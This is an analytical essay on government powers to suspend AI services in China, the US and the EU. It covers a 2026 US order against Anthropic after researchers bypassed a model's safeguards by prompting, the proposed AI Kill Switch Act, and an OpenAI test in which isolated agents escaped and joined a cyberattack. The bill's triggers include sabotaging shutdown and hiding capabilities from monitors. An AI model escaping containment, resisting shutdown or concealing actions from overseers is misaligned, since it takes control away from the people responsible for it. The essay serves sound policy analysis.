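Alibaba gave Qwen users six days' notice before the first characters went offline, and users lost access to their old conversations. Doubao users had twelve days' notice, then three months to export their chats or move their characters to Maoxiang before ByteDance deleted the data on 15 October. According to Sixth Tone, the two services' servers are not connected, so users doubted that a transferred character would still be the one they knew.

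Li Linlin, 24, told the Associated Press that she cried for days. She had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. Other users deleted the apps in protest, uploaded their chat histories to rival services, or urged people to call the companies and the authorities. Many suspected that the government wanted women to have more children. The AP report gives no evidence for this beyond China's general policy of encouraging births.

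Regulators have a reasonable case for acting before the harm becomes widespread. Yolanda Ma, a specialist in AI governance, told the Associated Press that Chinese regulation often tries to pre-empt problems, and pointed to suicides among young Americans who had used AI companions. One former Doubao user's experience supports the concern. She had modelled a character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that this became an addiction that kept her attached to the past. She still grieved intensely after the shutdown, and paid to recreate the character elsewhere.

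Her account supports setting early limits on such products more than it supports ending them at short notice. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants platforms to let users save memories and move their characters when a service closes. The companion rules require advance notice of a closure where possible, but six days' notice is very little for someone who has talked to a character every day for two years.

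### Services that resell foreign models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially support users in mainland China, so many developers reach ChatGPT and Claude through relay services (*zhongzhuanzhan*). A typical operator buys or mass-registers foreign accounts, runs a server abroad and resells access for far less than the official price, according to China News Weekly's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026).

The best-documented closure involved a criminal case. In May 2026 a Shanghai operator known online as Guapi announced that he was closing his service. He wrote that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, and that he was on bail and expected to be convicted. The case concerned how he had obtained that access, so it isn't an example of suspension under the Interim Measures.

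On 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned the public about relay services. Its concerns included data leaks, privacy breaches and unauthorised transfers of data abroad, according to the South China Morning Post's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026).

More relays closed or dropped foreign models around the start of August, but the evidence of official pressure in those cases is weaker. It comes mainly from *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026), an article in the Epoch Times, which strongly opposes the Chinese Communist Party. The article reproduces an unverified screenshot in which an operator told customers that Hangzhou police had summoned and punished him and were demanding the removal of unlicensed relays. The account is plausible, given the Shanghai case and the ministry's warning, but it doesn't establish that there was a national order.

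According to the same article, Yunwu API, a relay run by a Chongqing company, gave a different explanation. It stopped serving foreign models just before midnight on 31 July and told customers this was because its contract with its supplier had expired. Its website stayed online.

*AI中转站的生死一梦*, a contributed column in TMTPost, reports that people in the trade estimated that 60–70% of the relay sites findable online disappeared in the three months after May. There is no official count. The column gives three causes of closure: police or internet regulators took action, operators fled after seeing others arrested, or foreign AI companies banned the accounts a relay depended on. Only the first is an exercise of Chinese state power, though users see the same dead website in each case.

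Many small relays also reappear under new web addresses, according to the column. Some resellers operate openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building with about 30 tenants, six of which sell access to Claude, according to one occupant.

### Targets, grounds and missing information

The kind of violation may partly explain why regulators appear to stop small companies and spare large ones. ByteDance could add labels while its apps kept running, but a studio reselling ChatGPT had no lawful version of the service to offer. Regulators may also hesitate to interrupt a product with hundreds of millions of users. The published cases cannot settle whether regulators treat large companies more leniently, because the CAC selects them to warn others and doesn't present them as a representative sample.

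The grounds for action are more consistent. The most common are missing filings, registrations or assessments, followed by banned or sexual content and poor labelling. Regulators never stopped a model in these cases because its capabilities were dangerous, for example because it was good at finding ways to break into computer systems.

Regulators disclose least about what happens after they act. Campaign notices give totals but do not list the services, and reports of individual cases often omit the legal article, the length of any suspension and the conditions for resuming. The Jiulongpo order is unusual because it specified how many days the suspension would last, but it is not publicly clear whether the writing function resumed when that period ended.

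## How the power compares with emergency shutdown powers elsewhere

Chinese regulators mostly suspend an AI service as a penalty for breaking rules. An emergency power would let officials stop a dangerous system before completing a penalty case. The United States has no law granting such a power over AI, although it used export controls to similar effect in June 2026. A bill in Congress would create the power. The European Union can order companies to withdraw AI products from its market.

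| | China's service rules | US directive of June 2026 | US AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | A serious or uncorrected violation; for some services, a security risk alone | A reported way around a model's safeguards | An incident such as loss of control or resistance to shutdown | A system that breaks the rules or presents a risk; a model the Commission finds it necessary to withdraw |
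| Who decides | The CAC, its local offices and other departments | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | National authorities for systems; the European Commission for general-purpose models |
| What stops | A service, a function or new sign-ups | Foreign nationals' access to two models | A model's operation, or access to it | Sale and supply; a recall can also disable use |
| Evidence needed | Officials' own findings | None published | The Secretary's finding that an incident has occurred | An evaluation for systems; no fixed standard for models |
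| Who reviews it | A higher authority or a court | No stated procedure | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | National or EU courts |
| How operation resumes | No general rule; some orders set a period | Government approval, in stages | No rule | No detailed procedure |

### China's own emergency provisions

The Cybersecurity Law has a binding chapter on network emergencies, separate from its penalties for banned content. When the risk of an incident is rising, the chapter provides for monitoring, assessment and public warnings. After a cybersecurity incident, Article 57 lets the authorities require network operators to take technical and other necessary measures to remove the danger and stop it from spreading. Article 60 allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident, if the State Council approves.

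Officials could plausibly use Article 57 to have an AI system disconnected if it was attacking computer networks, even if the public had never had access to it. But the chapter containing Article 57 was written for network incidents, so it would not clearly help if a laboratory held an unreleased model that could assist in making a biological weapon, because there would be no incident to respond to. The Interim Measures would not help either, since they cover only services offered to the public.

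China's other documents on AI emergencies are not binding. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance and cannot by itself authorise a shutdown order. The national cybersecurity standards committee issued ethics and safety guidelines in May 2026. They call on service providers to "establish emergency intervention mechanisms", according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of stopping powers by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel.

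In November 2026 an official described planned laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important AI applications, and safety standards covering development through deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, gives no text or starting date for these laws or standards. Because the standards would cover development, they could apply to unreleased models, but it isn't known whether officials would gain the power to stop one.

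No published Chinese rule yet clearly covers a dangerous model that its developer has never released. This gap may matter less in practice, because a company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product would probably not refuse an informal request to switch a model off.

### The June 2026 directive against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

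Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

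The US government's order did not itself shut the models down, but it had that effect because it left the company almost no choice but to withdraw them.

The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis, so the fullest account of its reasons comes from Anthropic, the company it acted against. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

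Anthropic replied that the bypass was too minor to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could also produce the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. The company also objected to the process, accepting that government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanting a statutory procedure "grounded in technical facts".

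Access returned in stages:

1. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
2. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
3. On 1 July Fable 5 became available worldwide again, 19 days after the withdrawal.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it flagged more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government more early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No US statute required that approval, and the executive order on AI signed earlier in June disclaims any mandatory licensing.

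Anthropic might have struggled to challenge the directive in court, because the usual rules for suing a federal agency would mostly not have applied if the directive rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Chongqing order against the writing site Kaishanhou was more formal in that it cited the rules it was based on and had a fixed length.

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI complied under protest, according to Perez, and released the model more widely in July.

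### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a failure during an internal test of its models' hacking abilities. About 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

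The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

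The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after finding that one of these incidents had occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
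- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The order could stop the model from running, cut off all users or suspend particular accounts. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and its operating records, notify users where feasible and confirm that it had complied. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

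A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill has no rule on when a stopped system may restart.

The Act would probably not have covered the June case, in which Amazon's researchers worked around Fable 5's filters. Nobody reported that the model had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or caused large losses. A future administration with the same concern might therefore turn to export controls again, even with the Act in force.

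The bill might also not cover the kind of incident its sponsor cites in support of it. In a CNBC interview on 6 August, Lieu pointed to models' "unauthorized hacks of other companies", according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. Homeland Security could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exemption as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

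The bill would not apply to a laboratory that has never released a covered system. It is less clear whether the bill would apply to an unreleased model at a company that already sells a covered one.

The bill has not become law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was referred to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and in late November Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the new Congress begins. If it doesn't pass by early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

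### The EU's stop button and its withdrawal powers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to build them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them and bring them to a safe state, for example with a "stop" button. No public authority has the power to press the button. Article 26 requires an organisation using such a system to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

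These duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

National authorities' powers under the EU AI Act concern products on the market. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system in breach can require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system itself. Article 82 also covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. These powers can affect systems already in use, because a recall can include disabling them.

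The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026. Article 93 lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 comes closer than Article 14 to a power to shut down a powerful model, but it covers models on the EU market and would not ordinarily apply to one that its developer has not yet released.

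#### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The best-known suspensions of AI services in Europe came from data protection law. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated. Its concerns included the legal basis for using personal data in training and the lack of age checks. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making changes.

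In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores before the order.

Italy acted quickly and before completing its investigations, which makes these orders closer to emergency shutdowns than most Chinese suspensions are. But the orders were meant to protect personal data, and the authority would have had no grounds to act against a dangerous model that handled personal data lawfully. In the ChatGPT case, the authority also told the public what the company had to change before the service could return, which the Chinese notices and the American directive did not do.

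### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, independently coded each incident. Perez resolved their disagreements by a fixed procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

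In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from several sources:

| Who or what stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Perez judged that 632 of the 972 unstopped cases could in principle have been stopped, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. In 506 of those 632, the obstacle was legal or institutional, which supports giving someone clearer authority over some systems. Among systems that act with little supervision, such as robots and self-driving cars, the obstacle was usually technical, so a new legal power would not have helped much.

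The database covers only reported harms, many of them deepfakes and misinformation, and a quiet, successful stop is less likely to be recorded, so the 80% figure is not the share of dangerous AI systems that escape control. The two models' judgments of whether a stop had been feasible also matched in only about 60% of cases. The finding about missing authority is weaker still, because Perez's coding rules treated harmful AI content spread through platforms as a legal gap.

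Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI, including China's Interim Measures and its companion rules. He classifies both as powers over a service or its use, and describes Chinese rules generally as "built for information control". Only the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law provided a way to stop a system in operation. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in a real emergency.

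His classification of China's rules is convincing, but he overstates how slowly they work when he says that suspension comes only at the end of an escalation. Article 21 and the companion rules allow it earlier. His list of forty instruments also leaves out the deep synthesis rules, which allow suspension on risk alone, and the Cybersecurity Law's emergency chapter.

### The argument over a statutory emergency power

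The best argument for a statutory power is that governments will act in an emergency even without a suitable law, using whatever other powers they have, as the US government did in June. A statute could at least specify who decides, on what grounds and with what review. Lieu and Moran want clear federal authority for this reason, and Anthropic asked for a statutory process even though it objected to the directive.

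Perez would go further than the bill. He proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping an AI agent wherever someone could halt it, and an emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on. Switching off the model may not be enough if its earlier instructions are still running on other companies' computers. He also wants independent evaluators to have access to the evidence. Officials would need it because the source of an attack may not be clear at first. Hugging Face stopped the July attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, it would not have been obvious who should receive an emergency order.

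Opponents can object that such a power would leave much to officials' judgement. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that proposals for a kill switch leave unclear who triggers it, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies all three, but it defines loss of control very broadly. Models often do things their developers did not intend, so a Secretary who wanted to punish a company for political reasons could probably find an example to justify a shutdown order, which would remain in force during any appeal.

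A related danger is that a government could order a shutdown on weak evidence. If Anthropic's account is right, the government removed a widely used product over abilities that competing products also had. The bill sets no standard of proof and requires no outside technical opinion before an order. Adding both, along with a fast independent review, would address much of this concern while still allowing urgent orders.

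A shutdown can also cause harm, particularly where hospitals, banks or power companies depend on the model. The bill requires Homeland Security to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, and mentions moving users to a backup or an earlier version. It would be safer to require the department to assess that disruption before each order as well.

The last common objection is that shutdown rules entrench large companies. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in 2024 that the shutdown requirement in a California bill, which the governor later vetoed, would discourage developers from building on open models. The objection applies less to the Kill Switch Act, whose revenue threshold exempts small companies, than to China's filing system, which requires official review of even a new company's first public model.

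### What China's record can show either side

Supporters of an emergency power can cite China as evidence that regulators can hold broad suspension powers without halting an industry, since filings there keep growing and published suspensions are rare.

Opponents can reply that the same regulators also act against political content and publish too little about their cases for outsiders to judge them. Even if suspension orders are rare, that does not prove regulators are restrained, because companies may withdraw features before regulators issue one.

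Neither side can use the record to show whether an emergency shutdown would work, because no published case turned on a model's dangerous capabilities.

A suspension would also do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both published weights for some of their models. If regulators closed either company's chatbot, anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware could keep running the model. Removing the files from a download site would stop only new downloads from that site. The Italian order against DeepSeek had the same limit, and so would the Kill Switch Act, because a developer ordered to shut down its own service cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.
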